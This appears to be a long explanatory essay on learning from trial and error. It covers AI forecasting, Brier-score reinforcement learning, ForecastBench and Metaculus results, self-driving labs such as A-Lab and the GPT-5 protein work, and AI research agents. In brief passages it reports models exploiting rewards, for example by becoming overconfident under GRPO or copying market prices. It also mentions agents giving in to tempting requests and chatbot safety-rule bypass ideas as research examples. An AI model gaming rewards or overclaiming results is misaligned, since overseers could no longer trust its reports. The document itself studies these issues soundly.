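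Other evidence would be easier to collect. A tester could make the same tempting request in the first month and the sixth, with nothing else changed, and see whether the agent still gave in. The tester could also give the agent's notes to a fresh copy of the model. If the notes contain the lesson, the fresh copy should do as well from its first day as the experienced agent.

A growing bank balance is weak evidence of learning. Astra's average profit is about $41 a day, but a model that started with a good pricing rule and never revised it would also see its balance grow all year. Rising daily profit would be better evidence, though it could still result from summer demand or from the agent having more money to spend on stock. Every model on the Vending-Bench 2 leaderboard gets the same tools and starts with no sales history, so the jump from Opus 4.6 to Astra measures the difference between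 the two models, not how much either learned during its year.

### Teaching founders to drop an idea

Researchers have run randomised trials of this sort with people. In *A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision Making*, Camuffo, Cordova and colleagues (2020) randomly divided 116 Italian start-ups into two groups and followed them for about a year. Both groups had ten training sessions on getting feedback from the market and judging whether an idea was feasible. Founders in one group also learned to work like scientists, by stating a theory of why their idea should succeed, deriving predictions from it, testing them rigorously and acting on the results. Founders in the other group judged their ideas in their own way.

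For example, a founder planning to deliver groceries might believe that parents will pay because they have no time to shop. That theory predicts that busy parents will sign up more often than parents with free afternoons. If they don't, the founder has learned that something is wrong with the reason behind the plan, which is more useful than knowing only that sales were poor.

The founders who learned the scientific method earned more revenue on average and were more likely to switch to a different idea, but they were no more likely to give up altogether in the early stages. *A scientific approach to entrepreneurial decision-making* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2024) covered more firms, 759 in four trials, and its trained founders did abandon their ideas more often. They also tended to make a few major changes of direction, while other founders more often made none or kept changing.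 Most new product ideas fail when companies test them, so being willing to stop early can save a lot of money.

The trials resemble Project Vend in that somebody from outside supplied a better method. But Camuffo and colleagues gave both groups the same amount of training and chose at random who would learn the method, so they can attribute the difference between the groups to the method. The founders also had to apply a general method to their own ideas, while Claudius got a specific instruction to look up prices and delivery times.

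The larger study isn't an entirely separate check, because its 759 firms include the original 116. Founders who sign up for a training course may also be more open to changing their minds than most. Many start-ups sell nothing in their first year, so a few successful firms can account for much of a difference in average revenue. Nobody knows how the abandoned ideas would have done if their founders had kept going. And because the trials compare founders with other founders, they don't show whether an untrained person would have stopped offering the discounts sooner than Claudius did.

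## Forecasting events and the results of experiments

The founders in Camuffo and colleagues' trials could spend months on an idea before finding out that it was bad. Someone who could predict the result would save those months. People and machines can practise prediction by trial and error, and a wrong practice forecast does almost no harm.

The best AI systems are now roughly as good as the best human forecasters at predicting public events whose outcomes are known within a few months. There is much less evidence about whether they can predict what will happen if somebody does one thing rather than another, which people need to know to choose a plan.

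### Scoring a probability

Suppose a forecaster gives a new law a 70% chance of passing by June. Whatever happens, she can claim that she allowed for it. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, measures how close she came:

Brier score = (p − y)²

Here p is the probability she gave, and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. She scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the law passes and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it fails. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 on every question.

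The squaring is what makes honesty pay. If the event's real chance is q, her average score will be

q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The first term is luck, which she can't control. The second is zero only when she states the real chance. If a law has a 70% chance of passing, a forecast of 70% has an average penalty of 0.21, while forecasts of 50% and 90% both average 0.25. If the penalty were the plain distance between p and y, she could lower it by exaggerating, because a forecast of 70% would average 0.42 and a forecast of 100% only 0.30.

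The score also reflects how much a forecaster knows, which calibration alone doesn't. If half of all such laws pass, a forecaster who can correctly sort them into those with a 90% chance of passing and those with a 10% chance scores 0.09, while one who always says 50% scores 0.25.

### Training on questions with known answers

A computer can calculate a Brier score as soon as the outcome is known, so the score can serve as a reward. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, used this reward to train a fairly small language model with 14 billion parameters. They used events that had already happened, because waiting for thousands of new ones would have taken too long.

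The researchers collected 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a betting website where the price of a bet works as a probability. For each question, they picked a random date between its opening and its scheduled close, gave the model news headlines from before that date, and asked for a probability. The reward was the negative of the Brier score. An answer without a usable probability earned −1, the worst possible reward. The model saw each question only once, in date order, because on a second pass it learned the answers. In a larger run, the researchers added about 100,000 questions that a program had written.

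The first training method, GRPO, made the model very overconfident. GRPO compares several answers to the same question and reinforces the better ones. Suppose an event has a 90% chance, and the model answers once with 90% and once with 100%. When the event happens, the 100% answer scores better by 0.01. When it doesn't, the 100% answer scores worse by 0.19. Over ten such events, the 100% answer gains 0.09 and loses 0.19 on average, so the model should learn to answer 90%. But standard GRPO divides the differences by the spread of the scores on that question, which makes every gain and loss the same size. Because the 100% answer scores better nine times out of ten, training then pushes the model towards certainty.

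With this method, 39% of the model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. When the question was whether Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event, the model's reasoning described the chance as "almost zero" and its forecast was 0. When Turtel and colleagues removed the division, only 8% of forecasts were that extreme, but some answers became gibberish or switched between English and Chinese. The researchers added penalties for garbled text and also tried a related method, ReMax, which gave the best results.

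They tested the model on 1,265 later questions, combining seven of its forecasts for each:

| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| The model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| The model after training | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| OpenAI's o1, a much larger model | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket prices | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Training reduced the model's calibration error, the average gap between its stated probabilities and how often the events happened, from about 9 percentage points to 6. It also closed about 40% of the gap in accuracy between the model and the market. The market's bettors had an advantage because they could read anything, while the model saw only headlines.

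Turtel and colleagues also simulated small bets on every test question. The trained model made $52 on bets costing $433, compared with $39 for o1. Nearly all of its profit came from questions the market priced between 40% and 60%. When the market was confident, the model's bets against it did no better than chance.

### Answers that leak

A model can practise on questions about years of past events in a few days, but the practice is worthless if something reveals the answers. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways this happens.

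The choice of questions can reveal some of the answers. Suppose a researcher in 2025 collects questions that already have answers, and one of them is whether anyone will find life on Mars before 2040. The answer must be yes, because a "no" couldn't be confirmed until 2040. Search engines can also reveal later information. A date filter may let through an article updated after the event, and the ranking of results may reflect what later turned out to matter. A model's stated training cutoff is also only a rough guide to what the model knows.

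Paleka and colleagues add that a model can score well by repeating human forecasts it finds online, so a good score may not reflect its own forecasting skill. They also note that in a contest where only first place counts, a reckless strategy that usually fails may have a better chance of winning than an honest one.

Turtel and colleagues took precautions against these problems. Every test forecast was dated after the last training question had settled. To deal with the Mars problem, they kept only test questions whose original closing date had already passed. They also had another model, o3, look for news that wasn't yet available on the forecast date, and dropped the questions it flagged. These steps help, but o3 could have missed some leaks. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report on a system that searches for its own evidence, calls it surprisingly hard to keep later information out.

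The safest test uses questions that nobody can answer yet. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) describes a model that finished training by 25 August 2026. Its developers then tested it on Polymarket questions that opened on or after 31 August.

### Models that look things up for themselves

A forecaster needs to know where to look for information as well as how to judge it. *FutureWorld* (2026) points out that Turtel and colleagues' model couldn't learn where to look, because it worked from headlines that somebody else had collected. *FutureWorld* describes a system that lets a model search while questions are still open and rewards it once the results are in.

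*Do Your Own Research* (2026) is perhaps the closest successor to the 2025 study. It trained a newer model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, to search for evidence and then give a probability, again with a reward based on the Brier score. All the questions settled after the original model was released, so its training data couldn't have included the answers. The researchers also hid market prices during training so that the model couldn't earn its reward by copying them.

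The researchers trained the model on 2,113 questions, and it tried each one eight times. Those nearly 17,000 attempts still gave it only 2,113 outcomes to learn from, and it couldn't learn whether an unlikely event was a fluke by trying the same question more times. The researchers tested it on another 265 questions, all of which settled after the last training question. This guards against leaks, but with so few test questions, a modest improvement in accuracy could easily be luck.

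A more capable general model doesn't necessarily forecast better. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, gave six models 3,000 settled questions without access to search. On events after their training data ended, four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192. A simple rule based only on how often such events happen would have scored about 0.216. Newer and more expensive versions of Claude had no statistically significant advantage over the others. Extra ability may help little without fresh information.

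### AI against the best human forecasters

The psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting experts' political predictions in the 1980s and found that they were often hardly better than chance. He later identified a small group of people who were consistently good at forecasting and called them superforecasters. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, which found that superforecasters could predict events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead.

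The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helps to lead, runs ForecastBench, a test that compares AI systems with superforecasters. Half its questions come from prediction markets and similar sites, and a program generates the other half from data such as share prices and economic statistics. In October 2025, the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best model and 0.081 for superforecasters, and projected that AI would match superforecasters in late 2026.

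It happened a little sooner. In July 2026, Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The columnist Tim Harford, in *الذكاء الاصطناعي يستطيع توقّع المستقبل.. فهل نتركه يفعل ذلك؟*, gives later scores on the test's own scale, where always saying 50% earns 50 and perfect foresight earns 100:

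| Forecaster | ForecastBench score |
|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 68.9 |
| Best specialised AI system | 68.8 |
| Members of the public | 62.8 |
| Ordinary language models | Just over 61 |

The superforecasters in this comparison made their predictions in July 2024, and the institute uses statistics to adjust for the difference in questions since then. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that AI systems keep improving while the human results come from a single point in time. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but the institute acknowledges the same weakness and planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

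Scores on market questions are also hard to interpret, because forecasters see the market's price before they answer. In *The Copier Line*, an independent analysis of the test's data, Dominus (2026) calculates that someone who just submitted that price would score about 70.9 on those questions. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price they had seen. Only the superforecasters, who scored 75.6, and Cassi's system, which scored 76.6, showed convincing evidence of improving on the price, and that evidence is weaker after accounting for the number of entries tested.

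Ordinary models forecast much better when given the market price. ForecastBench tests some models with and without it, and their typical score was 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, barely better than always answering 50%. A language model that appears to forecast well may therefore be passing on the judgement of people who bet money. Superforecasters also saw prices, so the comparison with them is fair in that respect.

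Contests on new questions avoid the problem of the old human baseline. Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs a seasonal cup in which hundreds of people and AI systems predict the same events. On 5 September 2026, an AI system won the cup for the first time, and other AI systems came second and fifth. The questions included the price of Brent crude oil and whether a hantavirus outbreak would spread beyond a ship's passengers. Jeffrey Liang, who built the winning system, told reporters he had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it.

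With that many entrants, the winner of a single contest is usually lucky as well as good. Liang's system was also leading a separate contest for AI systems, which suggests that luck wasn't the main reason for its result. But the world's best human forecasters don't necessarily enter the cup. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI company, compares such results to exhibition matches.

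Metaculus also pays ten professional forecasters to compete with the AI systems on the same questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals as a team beat a team of the ten best systems by 0.26 points per question, down from about 20 points in the spring of 2025. The difference has a p-value of 0.935, which implies a margin of error of around 6 points either way, so the two teams may be equal, or either could be moderately better. Individually, four of the ten professionals finished above every AI system.

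Together, these results make rough parity the best estimate for questions that settle within months. They are weaker evidence of how the AI systems reached that level. Cassi's system, for example, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines the forecasts of several models. Its developers have refined these steps, much as Anthropic's staff kept improving Claudius's shop.

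Developers can give an AI system only the information available on some past date, see how well it forecasts what happened next, change its instructions and run the same question again as though for the first time. Human forecasters can't learn from their mistakes this way, because a person who knows how an election turned out can't forecast it afresh. The method is less reliable if later information leaks to the system, and a developer who reruns the same questions often enough will end up with instructions that suit only those questions.

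### Predicting the result of an experiment

Predicting the result of an experiment is closer to judging a plan than forecasting an election is, because an experiment tests what an action does.

Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, used GPT-4 to predict the results of 70 survey experiments in the United States. In a typical experiment, researchers show some people a message, show the others a different message or none, and then ask everyone the same question. Hewitt and colleagues described an imaginary participant to GPT-4, showed it the message and asked how that person would answer. They repeated this for many imaginary people in each group and took the difference between the groups' average answers as the predicted effect.

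The experiments measured 476 effects on more than 100,000 people. The correlation between GPT-4's predictions and the actual effects was 0.85, at least as high as for human forecasters. It was 0.90 for studies that weren't published in time to be in GPT-4's training data, so the accuracy didn't come only from memorized results.

The high correlation means that GPT-4 could tell large effects from small ones, but it tended to overestimate their sizes. Its predictions were also considerably less accurate for megastudies, which test many ways of changing the same behaviour at once. Megastudies are closer to the choice a planner faces. Someone who has decided to send patients a vaccination reminder, for example, needs to know which of 20 similar reminders will work best, and the differences between them may be tiny.

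In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) examined whether a language model could predict which of two ideas for solving an AI research problem would score higher on a set of benchmarks. The ideas might be two ways of getting round a chatbot's safety rules, for example. They trained GPT-4.1 on about 6,000 pairs of ideas from published papers, together with the results, and connected it to a tool that finds related papers.

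On 1,585 newer pairs, this system was right 77% of the time, while o3 did no better than guessing, even with the same search tool. The researchers also recruited 25 human experts to judge a smaller set of pairs in language processing. The experts were right 48.9% of the time, about the same as guessing, while the system was right 64.4% of the time.

Since o3 was the more advanced reasoner, the system's advantage probably came from training on the results of thousands of other people's trials, more than any researcher could run in a career. But its accuracy fell to 63.6% on unpublished ideas, including some generated by an AI system. Unlike published ideas, the new ideas a researcher has to choose between have not already been screened.

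Results in neuroscience are similar. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024) tested 171 experts and language models on choosing between a study's real summary and a version with altered findings. The experts were right 63% of the time and the language models 81%. This is easier than real prediction, because the choice is between two finished summaries, and a small inconsistency may reveal the wrong one.

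### How often product ideas work

Companies with popular websites have unusually good records of how well people judge their own ideas. In an online controlled experiment, or A/B test, a company randomly assigns visitors to see either the old version of a page or a new one. Within a week or two, the company knows whether the change did what its designers intended.

Most of the product ideas that companies test fail to bring the expected improvement, even though somebody thought each one good enough to build. Kohavi, Crook and colleagues (2009), in *Online Experimentation at Microsoft*, reported that only about a third of the ideas tested at Microsoft improved the measure they were meant to improve. Another third made no clear difference, and the rest made things worse. Success is rarer on products that teams have already spent years improving. Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022), in *A/B Testing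 Intuition Busters*, list success rates of about 15% at Microsoft's search engine Bing, 10% at Booking.com and 8% for search at Airbnb.

People also overlook good ideas. *The Surprising Power of Online Experiments* (Kohavi and Thomke, 2017) describes a Bing employee's suggestion to change how the site displayed ad headlines. Managers gave it low priority, and more than six months passed before an engineer tested it. The change increased revenue by 12%, which was worth more than $100 million a year in the United States alone.

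When few ideas work, a team can learn false lessons from tests that appear to succeed. Suppose a company tests 1,000 ideas, of which 80 really work, and uses the usual standards of 5% significance and 80% power. It will detect 64 of the 80. Of the 920 that don't work, about 2.5%, or 23, will look like improvements by luck. So 23 of its 87 apparent successes, or 26%, are false.

A model that could predict these results would be valuable even if it were often wrong. Suppose 10 of 100 ideas would work, and a model approves 70% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones. It approves 7 good ideas and 27 bad ones, so testing only the approved ideas raises the success rate from 10% to 21%. The company still has to test those 34 ideas to find the 7 that work, and it won't find out that 3 of the rejected ideas would have worked too.

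### When the plan is your own

Forecasting contests leave out much of what makes a plan hard to judge. For example, forecasters are given the questions, so they may estimate the probability that a law will pass, but they don't have to think of the law. A planner has to come up with the options, and can be perfectly calibrated about how likely each is to work without having thought of a good one.

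Feedback on plans is also less complete than feedback on forecasts. A forecaster learns the outcome whether she gave the event a 30% or an 80% chance. A manager who gives a plan a 30% chance will probably drop it and never find out whether it would have worked. She sees results mainly for the plans she liked, and on average those will do worse than she expected, because the plan that looks best is often one she has overestimated.

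Someone who carries out a plan sees what happened with it but not what would have happened without it. If sales rise after a price cut in December, the cut may be the cause, or holiday shopping may be. An A/B test solves this by running both versions at once, but nobody can do that with a merger or a career change.

A prediction about a plan can also change the result. A manager who expects a project to fail may give it her weakest staff, and its failure will then confirm her forecast. This does not happen when the forecaster has no influence over the event, although Harford notes that forecasts are often attempts to shape the future as well as describe it.

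A conditional forecast is a prediction of what will probably happen if some other event occurs, for example how the economy will do if the Democrats win an election. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (November 2026), based on conversations with staff at the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional forecasts than on ordinary questions when the institute tested them about a year earlier. The staff thought that AI was improving but still behind top superforecasters, and were preparing a better test.

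Even an accurate conditional forecast may not help anyone choose what to do. For example, a bad economy can help the Democrats win and then persist after the election, so a Democratic victory would predict a bad economy without causing it. A planner needs to know how things would differ if only the decision changed. AI systems could try to estimate this by making many conditional forecasts that account for other factors, such as the state of the economy before the vote. One company does something like this, but nobody has published a study of how well it works.

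Causal forecasts are hard to check because nobody can replay history with one decision changed. The institute is therefore using Freeciv, a free strategy game in which players build civilisations. Researchers can load a saved game, change one decision and play on many times, then compare the results with what an AI system predicted. This could show whether AI systems are worse at causal questions than at ordinary ones in the game. The real world is harder to forecast, so the scores won't carry over to it, but the difference in accuracy between the two kinds of question might.

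### Slow results and single cases

Telling a forecaster's skill from luck takes many outcomes. Even with 1,265 questions, the Brier score of Turtel and colleagues' model had a margin of error of about ±0.012. With a tenth as many questions, the margin would have been about ±0.04, which is larger than the whole improvement from training. Comparing two forecasters on the same questions narrows the margin somewhat. But a manager who makes one major decision a month would need about 105 years to collect 1,265 results.

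Developers have found several ways to avoid the wait for outcomes, each with a drawback. One is to ask about events that settle quickly. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* used a language model to write questions with answers due in three to seven days. A model can collect many results this way, but no one knows whether skill at predicting the next week carries over to predicting the next decade.

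Another approach is to replace the outcome with the current market price. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) trained small models on 512 popular Polymarket questions and treated the price as the correct answer. This makes the reward immediate and less noisy, because a price of 63% carries more information than a yes or no. However, the model can't learn to forecast better than the market, and most plans have no market price to train on.

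Learning by trial and error is also harder when successes are rare, even if results come quickly. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) trained models on questions with many possible answers, such as who will win a post. When the reward was based only on the Brier score, a low-confidence guess received almost the same reward whether it was right or wrong, so training did little to encourage guessing. Adding a separate bonus for correct answers led the models to replace most of their "unknown" answers with low-confidence guesses.

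There is almost no record to learn from for outcomes decades away. Astral Codex Ten mentions a single study of 25-year forecasts, all by people. The Metaculus Cup covers only about four months. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, told reporters that he thinks human judgement still has an edge over periods of years, but competent AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for anyone to check.

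Many results can also amount to a single piece of evidence. Top forecasters, both human and AI, have underestimated progress in AI year after year. In the summer of 2026, for example, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous unsolved questions in mathematics, before the end of the year. Some experts think the forecasters' method is flawed because it starts from how often things happened in the past and adjusts only a little for the present. Others reply that all these questions depend on the same trend, so dozens of wrong forecasts may be one mistake counted dozens of times. The results so far can't show which group is right.

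## Laboratories where AI chooses the next experiment

A chemist who can't predict which recipe will work has to try some, and each attempt takes materials, machine time and often most of a day. In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses the attempts and robots carry them out. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes a cycle in which the software uses the information it has so far to select an experiment, then turns that experiment into instructions for the machines. The robots run the experiment, instruments measure the product, and the result helps the software choose the next experiment.

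A mistake does more harm in these laboratories than in a practice forecast, because a wrong command can break equipment or waste scarce materials. The software therefore has to learn as much as it can from each trial.

### A safe bet or an unknown

The usual way to choose the next experiment is Bayesian optimisation, which *La Agente Óptima* (2026) calls the algorithm of choice for many such tasks in chemistry. It fits a statistical model to the results so far. The model predicts the result of each untried experiment and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. It assumes that similar conditions give similar results, so its predictions are fairly certain for conditions close to past trials and uncertain for the rest.

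Suppose the best yield so far is 60%, at 75 °C, and the model makes these predictions for three other temperatures:

| Temperature | Predicted yield | Chance of beating 60% | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 °C | 45% ± 5 | 0.1% | 0.0 points |
| 80 °C | 62% ± 2 | 84% | 2.2 points |
| 120 °C | 55% ± 15 | 37% | 3.8 points |

The last column is the average gain over the best yield so far. A disappointing result counts as zero, since the chemist can always go back to 75 °C. The formula is

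expected improvement = (μ − best) × Φ(z) + σ × φ(z), with z = (μ − best) / σ

Here μ is the predicted yield, σ is its uncertainty, Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve below z, and φ(z) is the curve's height at z. At 120 °C, z is −0.33, so the expected improvement is −5 × 0.369 + 15 × 0.377 = 3.8.

The software would try 120 °C next. A trial at 80 °C is much more likely to beat the record, but only by a small margin, while 120 °C might yield 75%. If the yield at 120 °C is only 50%, the model might lower its prediction for nearby temperatures to 51% ± 4. The expected improvement at those temperatures is then about 0.02 points, and 80 °C becomes the better choice.

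This rule ignores the price of a trial. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) gives a broader one, which is to choose the experiment with the highest

expected usefulness + η × information gained − λ × cost − κ × risk

The three weights express how much the laboratory cares about learning, money and safety.

### Powders that existed only in a database

A-Lab is a robotic laboratory in Berkeley that makes inorganic powders. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023), in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, describe its attempt to make 57 compounds that computer calculations predicted to be stable or nearly so. For each one, the laboratory worked through these steps:

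1. A model trained on published recipes finds known materials that resemble the target and proposes up to five sets of ingredients. A second model proposes the temperature.
2. Robots mix the powders, heat them in a furnace and grind the product.
3. An instrument fires X-rays at the powder. Crystals scatter X-rays at angles that depend on how their atoms are arranged, which produces a pattern of peaks. One program works out which compounds could have produced the pattern, and another refines the match and estimates how much of each is present.
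4. If the target makes up no more than half of the product, the laboratory tries the same ingredients 300 °C cooler to see which compounds form along the way. It then looks for ingredients that avoid the unhelpful ones.

The last step lets the laboratory learn why a recipe failed. One target was a compound of calcium, iron, phosphorus and oxygen. The first route passed through two compounds so stable that little energy was left to drive the final reaction. The software found another route that left almost ten times as much energy, and the yield rose by about 70%. It also kept a database of 88 observed reactions, so it could skip recipes that would fail in the same way.

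A-Lab ran for 17 days and tried 353 recipes for 57 target compounds, about six per target. According to the corrected version of the article, it made 36 of the compounds. Thirty of those came from the first step, in which the software bases its recipes on ones that human chemists have published. Only six depended on revising a recipe after it failed.

Seventeen targets failed, 11 of them because a reaction was too slow. The researchers reground the failed products by hand and heated them to higher temperatures, which yielded two more of the compounds. The software could not have found this solution however many trials it ran, because regrinding wasn't among its options.

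### Were they new?

The article first appeared as *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* and claimed 41 new compounds from 58 targets. A few months later, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, went through the published X-ray patterns and concluded that A-Lab had discovered no new materials at all. They found at least one problem with 35 of the 36 products they counted as claimed full successes:

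| Problem | Products affected |
|---|---|
| No evidence that the atoms had the predicted arrangement, when a known compound has the same atoms arranged at random | 24 |
| The predicted pattern fitted the measured one very poorly | 18 |
| The structure used for the fit wasn't the one predicted | 8 |
| The compound was the right one, but chemists had already reported it | 3 |

The most common problem concerns how atoms are ordered in a crystal. Two kinds of metal atom can alternate like the squares of a chessboard, or they can occupy the same positions at random. The calculations used to choose A-Lab's targets can represent only ordered crystals, so a database may list an ordered version of a well-known disordered compound as new.

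Five of the products contained lead, antimony and a third metal. All five are related to Naples Yellow, a pigment the ancient Egyptians used, and chemists had reported disordered versions of them in the 1980s. When the third metal is tin, the ordered and disordered versions have almost identical X-ray patterns, because tin and antimony scatter X-rays about equally. The measurement therefore couldn't show whether the laboratory had made a new, ordered compound or the disordered one that was already known.

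Leeman and colleagues identify a positive testing strategy, the habit Klayman and Ha described. The analysis showed that the target could explain the pattern, but often did not show whether known compounds explained it just as well. Chemists know so many compounds that a match with the target proves little until they rule out the others.

Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues replied in *Author Correction* (2026) that by "new" they had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. They had also reanalysed the patterns by hand, confirming 36 of 40 reported successes and calling the other four inconclusive. They removed one compound they had mistakenly included in the training data. Reviewers checked the new analysis.

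The claim of discovery no longer stands, but the two groups still seem to disagree about what A-Lab made, partly because they use different standards. Szymanski and colleagues count a compound as made even if its atoms are partly disordered. Leeman and colleagues wanted evidence of the predicted order, since that was often all that would make the compound new. They also had to reconstruct the data from published graphs, while Szymanski and colleagues had the original data but were checking their own work. The corrected result is decent evidence that A-Lab can often make a requested powder.

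### When the instrument is wrong

A laboratory can't learn reliably from its experiments if it misreads the results. Once A-Lab's software concludes that the target makes up most of the product, it stops looking for a better recipe. It also infers from its readings which reactions took place, and uses them to guide later recipes for other compounds. A misreading can therefore end the search for one compound too early and misguide the choice of recipes for others.

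More trials of the same kind won't necessarily reveal the mistake. The commuter in the first section could average out bad luck by driving home more often, but a clock that ran ten minutes slow would give her the wrong time every evening. Likewise, a second batch of the tin compound would give the same pattern and probably lead to the same wrong conclusion. The laboratory would need a different kind of measurement. Leeman and colleagues note that chemical societies often require a separate analysis of which elements a new material contains, but even this couldn't distinguish an ordered crystal from a disordered one with the same composition.

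### Cheaper protein

OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks chose cell-free protein synthesis, where results are easier to measure. In this method, scientists break cells open and use the extract, with DNA and other chemicals, to make protein without living cells. The test protein glows green, so a sample's brightness shows how much of it the mixture has made.

Smith, Wong and colleagues, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, describe how the language model GPT-5 designed the mixtures. A program checked that each design was physically possible, Ginkgo's robots ran it in plates with 384 tiny wells, and GPT-5 received the results before designing the next round. Its goal was to minimise the cost per gram of protein. The work took six rounds and six months:

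| Round | Plates | What was different |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 146 | GPT-5 started without any results; staff improved the stock solutions |
| 1 | 32 | GPT-5 had the results of round 0 |
| 2 | 64 | Staff began adding ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested |
| 3 | 48 | GPT-5 got a computer, the internet, fuller data and a paper describing the best existing recipe; staff improved the DNA and the cell extract |
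| 4 | 62 | Much the same as round 3 |
| 5 | 128 | Staff selected designs with a scoring guide written by experts |

These rounds covered 29,527 mixtures on 480 plates. The paper also gives overall totals of 36,000 mixtures and more than 580 plates, which are the figures in OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026).

The cheapest mixture made protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the $698 for the best existing recipe, from Olsen and colleagues (2025). It also made 27% more protein per litre. Only two of the 480 plates had serious design errors. In one, GPT-5 converted units incorrectly and filled every well with only two sugars.

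People loaded the machines, wrote the robots' procedures, prepared the cell extract, bought the ingredients and retested the best mixtures by hand in small tubes. They also made the results easier to learn from. In round 0, GPT-5 wrote in its notes that identical mixtures gave very different amounts of protein, with a spread of more than 40% of the average. Staff changed the solutions so that the machines could dispense them more accurately, and the typical spread fell to 17%. With four copies of each mixture, the uncertainty in its average fell from about 20% to 8.5%. Reaching that precision with the original solutions would have taken about 22 copies of each mixture.

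### How much of the saving GPT-5 found

Extract and DNA make up more than 90% of the cost of Olsen's recipe, which is 30% extract. Ginkgo's standard procedure, rather than GPT-5, set the amounts in every well at 25% extract and about 40% less DNA than Olsen's.

The paper's figures imply that a litre of the cheapest mixture costs about $1,280, compared with $1,676 for Olsen's recipe. If the paper's figures for the other ingredients refer to this mixture, those ingredients account for only about $64 of the saving, and using less extract and DNA accounts for the remaining $330 or so. GPT-5's main contribution was probably to get more protein out of less extract. The improved DNA and extract may also have contributed to this gain, and the comparison relies on Olsen's published yield rather than a new run of that recipe in Ginkgo's laboratory.

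The jump in performance in round 3 is hard to interpret because, as with Claudius's improvement, too many things changed at once. Round 1 is better evidence that GPT-5 learned from results. It found cheaper mixtures with similar yields, using less than a quarter as many plates as round 0, before anyone gave it new ingredients or the paper. GPT-5 also suggested several ingredients in Olsen's recipe before seeing the recipe, though this shows knowledge of biochemistry more than learning from trials.

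Results in the small wells also didn't always match results in the tubes, just as a robot's performance in a simulator can differ from its performance in the real world. The cheapest mixture made 3.04 grams of protein per litre in tubes but only 0.29 in the wells, where it gets less oxygen. When the team used another of the best mixtures to make twelve other proteins, nine were detectable and six were plentiful enough to see with a standard laboratory test.

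### Two choosers in the same laboratory

Smith and colleagues didn't run a rival method on the same equipment, so their results can't show whether GPT-5 chose better than Bayesian optimisation would have. An earlier paper, *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains* (2025), tested language models on choosing genes to alter and molecules to examine. When the researchers replaced the real results with random ones, the models did about as well, so they can't have been learning much from the results. Bayesian and related methods consistently did better than a language-model agent. *Compressing the Validation Bottleneck* (2026) still treats this insensitivity to feedback as a known weakness and describes a system designed around it.

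A newer test gave the opposite ranking. *A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories* (2026) describes a robot that mixes dyes to match a target colour, with either a language model or Bayesian optimisation choosing the mixtures. Over six campaigns of 48 rounds each, the language model reached the target in fewer rounds. Six campaigns is a very small sample, and the language model may have won with better first guesses, since it has some idea of how dyes combine before it starts. Feeding it random results, as in the 2025 study, would help show whether it was learning from its trials.

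### Research without a score

Experiments on a computer are quick, cheap and easy to repeat, so AI research looks like a good place for AI systems to learn by trial and error. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. One was about the personas language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when the data a model receives no longer resembles the data it was built for. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for using the model, separate credit for running experiments, and web access. The two papers' authors then graded the agents' work as they would a conference submission.

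The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashed machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Before the study, 9 of 11 collaborators who answered a survey question predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. But the original authors scored the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents began with reasonable ideas, similar to the authors' own first ones, and dropped them after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data. The agent working on the detector ruled out six approaches within 14 hours, with 110 hours left. It then wrote a paper arguing that the kind of detector it had been looking for had no advantage. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

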